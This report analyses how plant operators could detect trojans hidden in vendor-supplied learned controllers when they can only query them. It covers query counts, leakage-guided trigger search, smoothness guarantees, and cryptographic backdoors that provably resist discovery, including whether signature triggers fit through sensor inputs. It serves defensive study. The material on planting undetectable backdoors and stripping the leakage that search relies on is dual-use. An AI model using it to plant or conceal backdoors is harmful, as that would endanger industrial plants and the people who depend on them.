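# Detecting trojans in vendor-supplied learned controllers with only black-box access

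## What a plant operator receives, and what a trojan in it would be

A learned controller is a control law produced by training instead of from an engineer's equations. It takes in sensor readings and setpoints (the values the operator wants the process to hold) and outputs actuator commands, such as a valve position or a pump speed. It is usually a neural network, a function with many numerical parameters, called weights, which training adjusts until the function performs well. The conventional alternatives are PID control, which computes a command from the present error, the accumulated error and the error's rate of change, and advanced process control, which uses a mathematical model of the process to supply setpoints to the PID loops. Vendors market learned controllers for jobs that neither method handles well. Most of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning, in which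 an algorithm tries actions, receives a numerical reward for good results, and shifts towards the actions that brought higher rewards. The training runs on a simulator or on recorded data to avoid trials on a live plant.

### How one reaches a plant

The best-documented case is a butadiene purification tower at ENEOS Materials' Yokkaichi plant in Japan. Operators there used to adjust two valves about every fifteen minutes to hold the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), sponsored by the controller's vendor, Yokogawa, relays an account that ENEOS Materials manager Yoshiro Sakura gave at a Yokogawa user conference. The two companies built a simulator from plant data and trained the controller on it. Engineers trained it further whenever they found its behaviour hard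 to explain. Then, for six months, operators read its recommendations and typed in the ones they accepted, before it got direct control of the valves. In early 2022 it ran the tower for 35 days without a manual takeover, and it has since run for more than four years. Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control.

Siemens Energy's *GT Auto Tuner* adds a neural-network control policy to the company's own gas turbine controls to adjust combustion continuously. The first customer was Dubai's electricity and water authority, for five turbines at its Jebel Ali M Station. In Power Progress's *Utilizing reinforcement learning tools for real-time optimization of aging gas turbines*, Mirko Düsel of Siemens Energy says the whole upgrade gives up to 3.5 MW more from each turbine and up to 10% less nitrogen oxide. Düsel also says the reinforcement learning methods of the time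 would have needed about a hundred years of turbine operation to train on, so the company developed a method that needs far less.

Cooling is the newest market for learned controllers. Phaidra (2026) sells an agent that reads the power draw of computer racks and sends setpoints to the coolant distribution unit before the heat reaches the fluid. The company reports that temperature overshoot in tests at CoreWeave and NVIDIA sites was 75% to 80% lower than with well-tuned PID control. The agent will also go into prefabricated data centres from InfraPartners, according to Mann Publications' *InfraPartners and Phaidra Partner to Integrate AI Agents with Prefabricated AI Factories*. Buyers of those data centres will get a controller that InfraPartners did not train.

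Customers differ widely in how much of the training they see. ENEOS engineers took part in it. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several learned agents control acid gas removal. *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (Gas Processing News, 2025) reports that Yokogawa built the simulator, trained the agents on it, evaluated them and integrated them into its own control system. The same company therefore made both the controller and the test bench. At the other extreme, Yokogawa offers a service that lets customers train a controller themselves and load it onto a small industrial computer, though the algorithm, the learning service and the licence to run the result still belong to Yokogawa (Yokogawa, 2023).

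None of these vendors' announcements mentions giving the customer the controller's weights. (Judging by its name, Yokogawa's algorithm is a kernel method and may not use a neural network, but the operator's problem is the same.) Wolf, Schleipen and Frey write in *Secure Exchange of Black-Box Simulation Models using Functional Mockup Interface* that industrial partners commonly exchange simulation models in black-box form to hide intellectual property. An operator should therefore expect to be able to run the controller but not inspect its internals.

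### Trojan, trigger, payload

A trojan is hidden behaviour that somebody deliberately placed in a model and that stays inactive until a chosen condition occurs. Much of the literature calls it a backdoor. The trigger is the input or sequence of inputs that activates the trojan, and the payload is what the controller then does.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence community's TrojAI research programme, describes a toy example. The programme's testers trained software agents to cross a grid to a goal square without stepping in lava. A trojaned agent does this until five lava squares in the shape of a cross come into view, and then it heads for the lava. Two features of this example matter for a plant. The lava squares are in random positions, so the cross can appear by chance and an attacker need not touch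 the agent's sensors. The testers also trained the changed behaviour to last until the end of the run, even after the cross had left the agent's view.

The plant equivalent of the cross would be an unusual but reachable combination of conditions, such as feed composition, outside temperature and load. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, make the same point about a simulated wheeled robot. If the trigger is a rare but plausible state of the machine, quality assurance will struggle to test for it exhaustively. They also expect the attack's effects, such as the robot stopping just short of its charging point, to be mistaken for a malfunction.

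The harm a payload could do depends on the safeguards around the controller. At Yokkaichi, rule-based limits restricted the controller's actions, the old alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could switch it off. A trojan there would have had to work within those limits, but it could still have caused off-spec product, wasted steam and wear. A trojan could do more harm where the learned controller has wider authority, or where the interlocks were designed on the assumption that the controller is competent.

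Controllers can also misbehave without a trojan. A controller whose training data held no winter start-ups may handle the first one badly, which is an ordinary fault. Somebody may also search for an unusual pattern of sensor values that makes a sound controller err. Such a pattern is called an adversarial example, and the attacker changes only the input, whereas with a trojan the attacker has tampered with the model beforehand.

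Trojans are hard to distinguish from ordinary errors in practice. Reese and colleagues report that TrojAI's detectors kept raising false alarms on models that merely made mistakes, and the testers had to build unusually accurate models that resisted adversarial examples to separate the two signals. The programme also found what it calls natural trojans, weaknesses that a model learns from shortcuts in its training data and that an attacker can exploit like planted ones.

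A harmful behavior is a trojan only if someone put it there deliberately, and a controller's outputs don't show whether anyone did. A black-box test can establish at most that the controller does something harmful under some condition. This is often enough to decide whether to run the unit, since a valve that opens at the wrong moment does the same damage whatever the reason. It is not enough to decide whether to trust the vendor's other units.

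### Who could place one

The vendor has the most freedom to plant a trojan, because it sets the training objective, chooses the data and releases the finished file. But an honest vendor can pass on somebody else's trojan. In *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025) traced the supply chain of a learned control policy from public code and pretrained models, through software libraries, to the packaged file. They showed in Atari games that a tampered library can put a trojan into every policy trained with it, and that someone with a finished policy can add one without access to any training data. A tampered library is also a risk to customers who train their own controllers with bought tools, because retraining with the same tools brings the trojan back.

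Intruders can also tamper with a controller after training. The threat model of Younesi and colleagues includes tampering during manufacture and through remote software updates. An acceptance test covers only one version of the software, so each update has to be tested again. Phaidra calls its agent "self-learning". If that means the agent keeps changing in service, a test result starts to go out of date immediately. Insiders can tamper without breaking in. Reese and colleagues cite press reports of an intern at ByteDance who allegedly sabotaged the training of models there.

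According to the same report, dated January 2026, hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild. The programme tried its detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack. This is mildly reassuring, but a controller inside a vendor's cabinet is not in a public repository, and nobody has published a comparable survey of such controllers.

Whether the suspect is an intruder or the vendor changes the operator's position more than it changes the trojan. If the suspect is an intruder, the vendor can help, because it has the weights, the training records and the means to retrain the controller. The operator loses that help if it suspects the vendor, and it also has reason to distrust everything the vendor supplies for testing, starting with the simulator.

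### What "black-box" can mean

Black-box access means being able to give a model inputs and read its outputs without seeing its weights, code or training data. In practice, the term covers four quite different situations.

The weakest form of access is watching the unit run. The operator can read the controller's inputs and outputs, but the state of the plant determines the inputs. Human reviewers at Yokkaichi had this kind of access for six months. If the controller made a recommendation every fifteen minutes, the interval at which operators had adjusted the valves, the reviewers saw about 17,500 recommendations, all under conditions that happened to occur in the tower. A trojan that activates only under other conditions would go undetected in such a review. It would go undetected through four years of good service for the same reason.

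Next, the operator can run the controller in the vendor's simulator and test a cold start or a failed pump without risking equipment, within the range of scenarios the vendor built. But the simulated controller may differ from the one installed at the plant. Grid engineers face this problem even without malice. Unrealistic models of power plant controllers, such as those with no communication delay, are rather common, according to the *September 23 2025 Meeting Recap* (2025) from ESIG, a group that works on grid integration, and the Texas grid operator no longer accepts generic ones. The recap recommends either wrapping the actual control code so that it runs inside the simulation or validating the model against the real controller hardware. This is decisive for a trojan search, because a simplified model of the controller will not contain the trojan.

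Connecting the vendor's controller to the operator's own simulator is stronger still. Han, Cervantes Martinez and colleagues (2026), including a co-author from the utility Entergy, did this in *Towards Grid Code Compliance Testing at Real-Time Speeds*. They tested the controller of a large grid inverter, conventional as far as the paper describes it, which the manufacturer supplied as a compiled file. The file contained the actual field firmware and exposed only fixed input and output ports. They first replayed recorded waveforms into the controller by itself and compared its outputs with the originals. They then ran it in a closed loop with a simulated grid and tested its response to voltage dips, frequency shifts and a short circuit. The results stayed within 1% of the reference simulation. In this setup, the operator alone chooses the plant model and the disturbances. It still needs the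 vendor's cooperation, since running in real time required a second version of the file, compiled for Linux.

The strongest form of access lets the tester send any inputs, including combinations no plant would produce, and reset the controller's internal state between them. The Functional Mock-up Interface, a widely used standard for exchanging simulation models, has a feature that lets a unit store its state and return to it during a run, as Modelica Association's *FMI Profiles* explains. A tester who wants to try fifty endings to the same two-hour start-up can simulate the start-up once, save the state, and run each ending from there. But not every unit supports the feature, and a controller that keeps some of its state outside the declared variables will run normally but won't be restored correctly. Switching the power off and on is no substitute, because it returns the controller only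 to its starting state.

### Why a query is not a rollout

A query is one input given to the controller and the output read back. A rollout is one simulated run in which the controller drives a model of the plant over many time steps. Write *x* for the input and *u* for the command. For a controller without memory, a query reveals *u* = π(*x*), where π is the control law, and the tester may choose any *x*. In a rollout the next input depends on the last command:

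*x*ₜ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *u*ₜ, *d*ₜ)

Here *f* is the plant model and *d* stands for disturbances such as weather or a change of feed. The tester picks the starting point and the disturbances, and the controller and plant model determine what happens after that.

Queries and rollouts therefore each miss things that the other finds. A query can test a strange combination of readings that a thousand rollouts would never reach, but it returns only the controller's output at one moment, and a valve position that is harmless for one second may be ruinous if held for an hour. A rollout shows the consequences, but only for conditions that the loop visits. It also tests less than its number of decisions suggests. The inverter controller in the study by Han and colleagues acts every 166.67 microseconds, so a sixty-second run contains 360,000 decisions. Because neighbouring decisions are based on nearly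 the same inputs, the run is much closer to one test than to 360,000.

Memory widens the gap. Many controllers carry some state *h* from one step to the next; even a PID loop keeps the running total of past error. The command is then *u* = π(*x*, *h*), and each step also updates *h*. A single query after a reset tests π only at the initial value of *h*. If the trigger is a sequence of inputs, such as a certain load followed by a certain temperature, a tester who resets the controller before each query could try every possible *x* and find nothing.

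TrojAI built a task in which even a clean model's correct action depends on what it saw earlier. An agent sees an object in a first room, walks down a corridor, and at a junction must turn towards the matching object. A tester who shows the agent only the junction learns very little about which way it will turn at the end of a real run. To test a controller with memory, the operator has to feed it histories, through rollouts or long scripted sequences, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length.

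For an operator with one of these four kinds of access, three questions matter.

A tester may detect a trojan by hitting the trigger and seeing the payload. If the tester never hits the trigger, there may still be leakage, meaning small differences between the outputs of a trojaned controller and a clean one on inputs outside the trigger region (the set of inputs that activate the trojan). Detecting leakage usually requires reference models, which are controllers known to be clean or trojaned, to train or calibrate the detector. Researchers commonly score a detector by ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random trojaned model above a random clean one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

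The number of queries needed to detect a trojan depends on the trigger probability, which is the chance that one test input, drawn by the tester's method, falls in the trigger region. The attacker chooses the region and the tester chooses the method, and neither knows the other's choice for certain.

What would change if the operator also had a reset function, its own simulator, or weight access (the network's architecture and numerical parameters)?

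## How many queries it takes to hit an unknown trigger

The simplest search is to feed the controller random inputs and wait for the payload. Let *p* be the trigger probability, and assume for now that the controller has no memory and that the tester would recognise the payload.

A single random query misses the trigger with probability 1 − *p*. If the queries are independent, the chances multiply:

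P(all *n* queries miss) = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

A tester who will tolerate a chance η of missing the trojan needs (1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ η. Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ≥ ln(1/η) / −ln(1 − *p*). For small *p* the denominator is almost exactly *p*, so

*n* ≈ ln(1/η) / *p*

For 95% confidence, η is 0.05 and ln(1/η) is about 3, so the tester needs roughly 3 divided by the trigger probability in queries. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. The number of queries therefore depends much more on how rare the trigger is than on whether the tester wants 95% or 99% confidence.

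Suppose a trigger requires each of four sensors to read within a particular 5% of its range. If the tester draws every reading uniformly and independently, *p* is 0.05⁴, or 6.25 × 10⁻⁶. The tester then needs about 480,000 queries for a 95% chance of hitting the trigger, which takes eight minutes at 1,000 queries a second. If the trigger requires eight sensors, *p* falls to 3.9 × 10⁻¹¹ and the search takes about 7.7 × 10¹⁰ queries, or 2.4 years at the same speed. In a controller with memory, a trigger made of two four-sensor conditions in succession is as rare as the eight-sensor one.

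Only the sensors in the trigger affect *p*. If a controller reads forty sensors and the trigger concerns four of them, the other thirty-six can take any value. A trigger on one sensor would take 59 random queries to hit.

The tester can also choose values systematically instead of at random. Twenty evenly spaced values per sensor are enough to land in every possible 5% band, so testing all 20⁴ = 160,000 combinations is certain to hit the four-sensor trigger. If the tester doesn't know which four sensors matter, they can use a covering array, a table of tests in which every combination of values of any *t* inputs appears at least once. *New Covering Array Numbers* (2017) mentions the use of covering arrays in the search for hardware trojans. The number of tests grows only with the logarithm of the number of sensors, so reading forty sensors instead of ten increases it modestly. But it also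 grows as the number of values raised to the power *t*, so an eight-sensor trigger needs at least 20⁸ tests, which would take about ten months at 1,000 a second. The guarantee also holds only if the bands are at least as wide as the tester assumed. If they are 1% wide, four sensors already need 100 million tests.

### The same sum for rollouts

All of this assumes the tester can send any combination of readings. In a rollout, the readings usually stay near the setpoints, so a trigger far from them may come up very rarely.

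If one time step in 10⁹ meets the trigger, the formula gives about 3 × 10⁹ steps for 95% confidence of hitting it at least once, which is 95 years of plant time at one step per second. A simulator that runs a thousand times faster than the plant would need 35 days, and a hundred copies running in parallel would need a little over eight hours.

Even that estimate is optimistic, because neighbouring steps are so alike. If the plant stays in the trigger region for ten minutes per visit, each visit covers 600 steps, so visits must be 600 times rarer for the region to still account for one step in a billion. The time needed then rises from 95 years to about 57,000, or seven months with the hundred fast simulators.

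Counting whole rollouts is safer. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) shows that *N* independent rollouts all miss a rare event with probability exactly (1 − *r*)ᴺ, where *r* is the chance that one rollout contains the event. The paper studies learned models of a plant, not trojaned controllers, but the arithmetic is the same. In one of its test systems, random actions drive a simulated cart for 80 steps. The cart touches a wall in 31.7% of rollouts when the wall is near and in 0.24% when it is far away. It would take about 1,250 rollouts to have a 95% chance of touching the far wall at least once.

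The cart also shows that an event can be very rare in testing but routine in service, which is a worse problem than rarity alone. A model of the cart that leaves out the wall passes a random test whenever none of the sampled runs touches the wall. A planner that relies on the model then drives the cart into the wall in every episode, because the model predicts a large reward on the other side. Even where Aguilar Martín could prove that the test was informative, it covered only about 2% of the planner's later queries to the model. An operator would face the same problem with a trigger that needs deep winter if the simulator used for testing defaults to mild weather.

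The operator can partly control *r*. Starting runs from unusual states and adding harsh disturbances will raise *r* for many triggers, but can lower it for a trigger that needs a long quiet period.

### What a clever tester gains

A tester can draw inputs from a fixed distribution (passive testing) or choose each input after seeing the previous answers (adaptive testing). *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) compares how well passive and adaptive testers can estimate the risk in service, measured as an average loss between 0 and 1.

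Write *q* for the trigger probability in service, *p* for the trigger probability in testing as before, and Δ for the extra loss while the trojan is active. For a passive tester with *n* queries, Srivastava proves that the expected error is at least

(*q*Δ / 4)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

on one of two controllers, one clean and one trojaned. The argument is simple. The two controllers give identical answers until a query hits the trigger. With probability at least (1 − *p*)ⁿ the tester therefore has the same record for both and has to make the same estimate for both, although the true risks differ by at least *q*Δ. As an example, let the trigger be active 10% of the time in service but on only one test input in a million, with Δ = 1. After 100,000 queries the bound on the error is still 2.3 percentage points, for a controller whose added risk is 10 points.

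For adaptive testers, the proof uses a trigger region with no structure. A random function places each input in the region independently with probability *p*, so earlier answers don't help the tester choose which untried input to query next. The chance of a hit within *n* queries is therefore at most *np*.

Any strategy needs at least 0.95/*p* queries to have a 95% chance of hitting such a trigger, and plain random sampling needs about 3/*p*. Adaptive testing can therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of about three at most, from 480,000 to 152,000, which shortens the test from 2.4 years to nine months.

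Srivastava also derives a lower bound on the adaptive tester's error, (*p*Δ / 4)(1 − *np*). A randomly scattered trigger is on average as rare in service as in testing, so this bound contains *p* where the passive bound contains *q*. For the four-sensor probability, the bound is less than two in a million, too small for any operator to care about. The limit on the chance of a hit is more useful. The paper needs cryptography to make a trigger rare for an adaptive tester but common in service.

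An attacker who can set the sensor readings exactly could use a trigger like that in a plant controller's trojan. An attacker who waits for natural conditions needs a region that the plant can enter and remain in for a while. A tester can use the shape of such a region to plan a grid, as in the 160,000-query example. But if every miss returns exactly what a clean controller would have returned, an adaptive tester learns only that one more point is harmless, not which direction to search next.

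Srivastava gives a contrasting result for testers who can inspect the model's internals. They use a probe, a test that reads the network's internal state and flags whether the hidden condition is active. Let γ be the probe's accuracy on active inputs plus its accuracy on inactive ones, minus 1. Estimating the risk to within a tolerance *e*, with failure probability η, then takes no more than

(18 / γ²*e*²) · ln(12/η)

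samples from service and as many from testing. The trigger probability in testing doesn't appear in this formula. A probe that is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of input has γ = 0.8, and about 62,000 samples of each kind give the risk to within five percentage points at 95% confidence.

However, the formula assumes that someone has already built a working probe for an unseen trojan, and that the samples come from real service. A rarely triggered trojan also calls for a smaller tolerance, which requires more samples. If the trojan adds a risk of one in a thousand, a tolerance of five percentage points is far too coarse, and reducing it to one in a thousand raises the number of samples to about 150 million.

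Access to the weights doesn't make the problem easy in principle either. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers networks made of ReLU units, a very common type that outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive ones through. The problem is to decide whether some setting of a chosen group of inputs forces a given output whatever the remaining inputs are. This is Σ₂ᴾ-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems in a class that most computer scientists believe is harder than NP. That result concerns the worst case, and ordinary trained networks may well be easier. Weight access does make it possible to look for something other than the payload.

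### What the misses give away

A query that misses the trigger often still provides useful information, which the analysis so far has ignored. *What Response Marginals Miss* (Hwang and Seok, 2026) works out exactly how much the answers to unsuccessful queries can matter.

Hwang and Seok imagine a tester who holds one of 24 possible image classifiers and doesn't know which. Each classifier has one working trigger among 24 candidate patterns, and the tester has to name a pattern that works. The tester knows in advance how all 24 classifiers would respond to every pattern. A query puts a pattern on a picture and returns the class the classifier assigns to it. They built two such families of classifiers. The same patterns work on the corresponding classifiers in both families, and for each query, every class label comes back equally often across the 24 classifiers. The two search problems are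 identical by those statistics.

With 24 possible models, the best strategy needs four queries for the fast family and seven for the slow one. In the fast family, the wrong-class labels split the main group of possible models in half each time. In the slow family, a query may separate only one model from the rest. For *H* possible models, the fast family takes log₂(2*H*/3) queries and the slow one takes *H*/3 − 1, which gives 5 and 15 queries for 48 models. If the tester learns only whether the pattern worked, both families take *H* − 1 queries, or 23 for 24 models, because the tester has to try one pattern after another.

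Hwang and Seok also implemented the construction by training 168 image classifiers to behave as the two families prescribe, for *H* of 12, 24 and 48. All 6,048 responses that they checked matched the prescribed behavior.

A controller returns a real number instead of one of a few labels, so in principle the tester could learn far more from a miss. A valve command reported to the nearest 0.1%, for example, has 1,001 possible values. Whether the tester does learn more depends on leakage, meaning a change in the output when only part of the trigger is present. If the trojan in the four-sensor example shifts the command slightly whenever any one sensor enters its band, the tester could sweep the sensors one at a time, at twenty values each, and find the trigger in 80 queries instead of 160,000. With eight sensors it would take 160 queries instead of 26 billion. Without leakage, the tester learns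 from a miss only that the query did not hit the trigger, even if the command is reported to ten decimal places, and has to try one region after another.

Real searches fall somewhere in between, and the operator has less information than the tester in this puzzle. The operator has no list of 24 suspects with known responses and usually has no reference models. Without reference models, a small shift caused by a trojan can look like ordinary control action.

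Hwang and Seok also ran a search that shows how strongly leakage matters. They hid triggers in image classifiers as patterns of white pixels in an eight-by-eight patch, which allows about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ patterns. Their search program started from random patterns and repeatedly changed one pixel at a time in the more promising ones. Evaluating each pattern took 96 queries, so a budget of 32,768 queries covered only 341 patterns. On ordinary trojans, the program still found a working trigger in 87% to 89% of trials. Incomplete or approximate triggers change some of the answers from these trojaned classifiers, and the program can use those changes to find a better pattern. It succeeded in about 8% of trials on trojans designed to resist this kind of reconstruction, and in none on trojans that do not respond to near misses.

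The researchers developed the search program on the same models that produced these percentages, so the results may not hold for other models. But the gap between 87% and zero is too wide for this overlap to explain. The size of the trigger region alone doesn't reliably predict how long a search will take, and an attacker who knows that operators search by following leakage has a reason to remove that leakage.

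### When smoothness gives a guarantee

A tester facing a trojan without useful leakage can still rule out some payloads for certain, given one extra assumption. A function is Lipschitz with constant *L* if its output never changes by more than *L* times the change in its input:

|π(*x*) − π(*y*)| ≤ *L* · ‖*x* − *y*‖

A small *L* means that the controller's command changes slowly as its input changes. An operator who knows *L* can use each query to bound the command at nearby inputs as well.

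Suppose every sensor and the valve command are scaled to run from 0 to 1, distance is the largest difference on any one sensor, and *L* is 4. At least one sensor then has to move by a quarter of its range or more to drive the valve from fully closed to fully open. If a tester queries every combination of ten evenly spaced values per sensor (0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95), every input is within 0.05 of a queried point, so its command can exceed the command at that point by at most 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. If every queried command is at least 0.2 below the safe limit, the controller cannot exceed the limit on any input, even if it contains a trojan.

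The trouble is the number of grid points, which is 10 raised to the number of sensors:

| Sensors | Queries | Time at 1,000 queries a second |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁴ | 10 seconds |
| 8 | 10⁸ | 28 hours |
| 12 | 10¹² | 32 years |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 3 billion years |

Unlike in the random search, inputs that the trigger ignores also add to the number of queries here. Halving the margin or doubling *L* doubles the number of values to test per sensor, which multiplies the number of queries by 256 for eight sensors. If the controller's output also depends on past readings, each of those readings counts as another input.

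No method avoids this exponential growth in the worst case. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) studies the closely related task of finding the maximum of a black-box function and certifying that it is the maximum to within ε. In *d* dimensions a grid needs on the order of (*L*/ε)ᵈ evaluations, which is optimal for the worst functions. Other functions need fewer, because the tester can space the points more widely where the output is too far below the maximum to reach it over a short distance. A constant function takes the most evaluations to certify. A single query finds its maximum, but only a full grid can establish that there is "no hidden bump". A controller that behaves calmly at every tested input is in much the same position if its commands lie close to the limit.

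Smoothness also sets a minimum size for a trigger region. Aguilar Martín proves that if two functions with constant *L* differ by *a* at some point, they must differ by more than a tolerance *b* everywhere within (*a* − *b*)/(2*L*) of it. With *L* = 4, a trojan that moves the valve by half its travel at one point must move it by more than a tenth of its travel throughout a box spanning a tenth of each sensor's range, unless the box runs into the edge of the range. On a controller with four sensors, *p* is then at least 10⁻⁴, and 30,000 random queries give 95% confidence. To use this result, the tester needs a clean controller for comparison, or at least a rule that defines the acceptable command for each input. The result does not apply to discontinuous functions, which have no finite *L*.

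*Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the obvious way to estimate *L* when a system's equations are hard to analyse, which is to sample many pairs of points and take the steepest slope between them. This gives only a lower bound on *L*. In a trojan search, the steepest slopes may well be at the edge of the trigger region, and a tester who had sampled them would already have found the trojan. A guarantee based on slopes measured elsewhere therefore assumes what it is supposed to prove. *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025) states that strong guarantees over the whole state space are "generally infeasible" without prior knowledge such as a Lipschitz constant.

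An upper bound on *L* therefore has to come from somebody with the weights, or from a design that limits the slope. Other structural properties can serve the same purpose. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that derive guarantees from data, some of which rely on monotonicity, meaning that the output can only rise, or only fall, as a given input rises. If a controller is monotone in every sensor, its commands at two opposite corners of a box bound all its commands inside the box, so the tester doesn't need *L*. But a black-box test can't establish monotonicity or a bound on *L*, because a hidden bump would violate both.

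### What a clean result proves

Most operators will end up with neither a payload nor a guarantee, only a long record of queries in which nothing happened. What this record is worth depends on what the operator believed beforehand. Let *t* be the prior probability that the controller contains a trojan with trigger probability *p*. After *n* clean queries, Bayes' theorem gives the posterior probability

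*t*(1 − *p*)ⁿ / [*t*(1 − *p*)ⁿ + 1 − *t*]

If the prior probability of a trojan is 1% and the only suspected trojan has the four-sensor trigger, 480,000 clean queries reduce the probability to 0.05%. With the eight-sensor trigger, it stays at 1% to four decimal places.

An operator will rarely know which kind of trigger to expect. If the two are equally likely, the same test lowers the total probability of a trojan from 1% to 0.53%, and ten times as many queries lower it only to 0.50%. Nearly all of the remaining probability is on the rare trigger, which the test was very unlikely to hit. Because the attacker chooses the trigger, an operator who fears a competent attacker should put most of the prior on rare triggers, and will then learn very little from a clean random test. An operator worried about a careless attacker or an ordinary fault can learn a good deal from the same result.

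Engineers have faced a milder version of this problem for decades in nuclear protection software, where the target is a failure rate under realistic demands and nobody is trying to hide the failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the example of the Sizewell B power station in Britain, where the target for one protection system was at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Reaching 99% confidence that the system meets that target takes between 10,000 and 100,000 failure-free tests, and the formula at the start of this section gives 46,000.

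Salako and Zhao then consider an assessor who isn't sure that the tests are independent. They give a 5% prior probability to tests that are positively correlated, so that one success makes the next more likely, and take the least favourable beliefs consistent with this. As clean tests accumulate, confidence in the software rises, peaks, and eventually falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like evidence that the tests are all alike. In the extreme case, where every test repeats the outcome of the first, software that fails once in 10,000 demands passes any number of tests with probability 0.9999. A thousand rollouts from the same starting state with slightly different noise come close to this case.

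A related paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), lists innocent-looking reasons why faulty software might pass every test. The inputs may all have been easy, or an error in the test generator may keep it out of the failure region. If the vendor supplied the generator, that omission may be deliberate. The paper also shows that a positive prior probability that the software has no fault at all stops the collapse in confidence. Clean tests can then keep raising the assessor's confidence, because a perfect controller would pass however many were run. That prior has to come from evidence outside the tests, such as knowledge of how the vendor trained the controller and who had access to it.

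With such a prior, the operator can at least make a modest prediction. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) derives the worst-case probability of future failure-free operation when an assessor can specify only part of a prior. Suppose an operator is 90% sure that a controller has no trojan, but has no idea how rare the trigger would be if there is one. After *n* clean, independent queries, the method gives at least a 97% chance that the next *n* queries will also be clean. This lower bound drops to 93% for the next 10*n* queries and approaches 90% over longer periods. A clean record therefore supports a forecast for a period of service about as long as the test.

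That forecast holds only if the controller's inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test inputs. A change of season or feedstock can break that condition. An attacker who can set the sensor readings can break it deliberately, so the forecast is useless against such an attacker.

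## Trojans that provably cannot be found by querying

An attacker who can set the sensor readings can improve on a rare trigger by using cryptography to choose one that nobody else can find in any feasible number of queries, however cleverly they search. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that such a trojan exists for every training procedure. In their example, a bank buys a loan classifier from an outside trainer, who then sells applicants a small change to their details, such as different last digits in the requested amount, that guarantees approval. The bank cannot detect the trojan with any feasible amount of testing.

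### Finding the trigger would mean forging a signature

Imagine a tester who receives either an honestly trained model or a trojaned one, can query it but not look inside, and must then say which it is. A trojan is black-box undetectable if every feasible testing algorithm *A* reports a trojan almost equally often in the two cases:

|P(*A* reports a trojan | trojaned) − P(*A* reports a trojan | clean)| ≤ ν(*n*)

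Here *n* is the security parameter, which works like a key length. "Feasible" means the running time grows no faster than some power of *n*, and ν(*n*) shrinks faster than one over any power of *n*.

The proof relies on digital signatures. The holder of a secret signing key can compute a signature, a string of bits, for any message, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a message, even after seeing valid signatures for many other messages.

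Suppose a trojaned model gives the same output as the clean one except on inputs that contain a valid signature. A search method that found an input where the two differ, without the signing key, would be a method of forging signatures. If forgery is infeasible, the search is too. This holds even if the tester can query a clean copy of the same controller alongside the suspect one, because the outputs will match on every query the tester can feasibly construct.

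The theorem assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to invert. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. Any one-way function is enough, so breaking one particular signature scheme would not invalidate the theorem.

The theorem also covers models that output a number between −1 and 1, such as a scaled valve command. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) has since applied the idea to image classifiers, with proofs and experiments.

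Seeing triggers in use does not help anyone make new ones. An operator who recorded an attack could replay the input and trigger the payload again, which would be excellent evidence of a trojan, but could not predict the next trigger. The replay would also have to match the original input bit for bit, which may not be possible from plant data archives because they often store rounded or compressed readings.

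The theorem does not cover two kinds of evidence. Checking a signature takes computation, so a tester who can measure the controller's processing time may notice differences between inputs, unless the vendor's file does the same work on every input. The weights may also reveal the checking mechanism, since Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it from someone who reads them. Such a reader could learn that a trojan exists and still be unable to find any trigger.

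In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) argues that an attacker who can influence a model only through the labels of poisoned training data cannot plant a trojan of this kind. If training teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples could learn it by rerunning the same procedure. Poisoned labels therefore cannot install a trigger that nobody can feasibly learn. Kaneko tested this on four language models with a secret-key trigger. In the easy version, the attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together, and in the cryptographically hard version both stayed at chance. A signature trojan in a controller would thus point to somebody who could write its weights or code, such as the vendor, an intruder or someone who tampered with a library.

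### What fits through the sensors

The proof needs inputs with more bits than the signature. A photograph has far more than enough, but a plant controller's input may not. Goldwasser and colleagues do not discuss plants, and the estimates in this section are by this report's author.

Twelve sensors read at 12 bits each deliver 144 bits per time step. Ed25519, a widely used signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures. The shortest signatures in ML-DSA, a US standard designed to resist quantum computers, are 19,360 bits long. Neither fits into one set of readings, so a controller with no memory and no other inputs could not contain a trojan based on either scheme.

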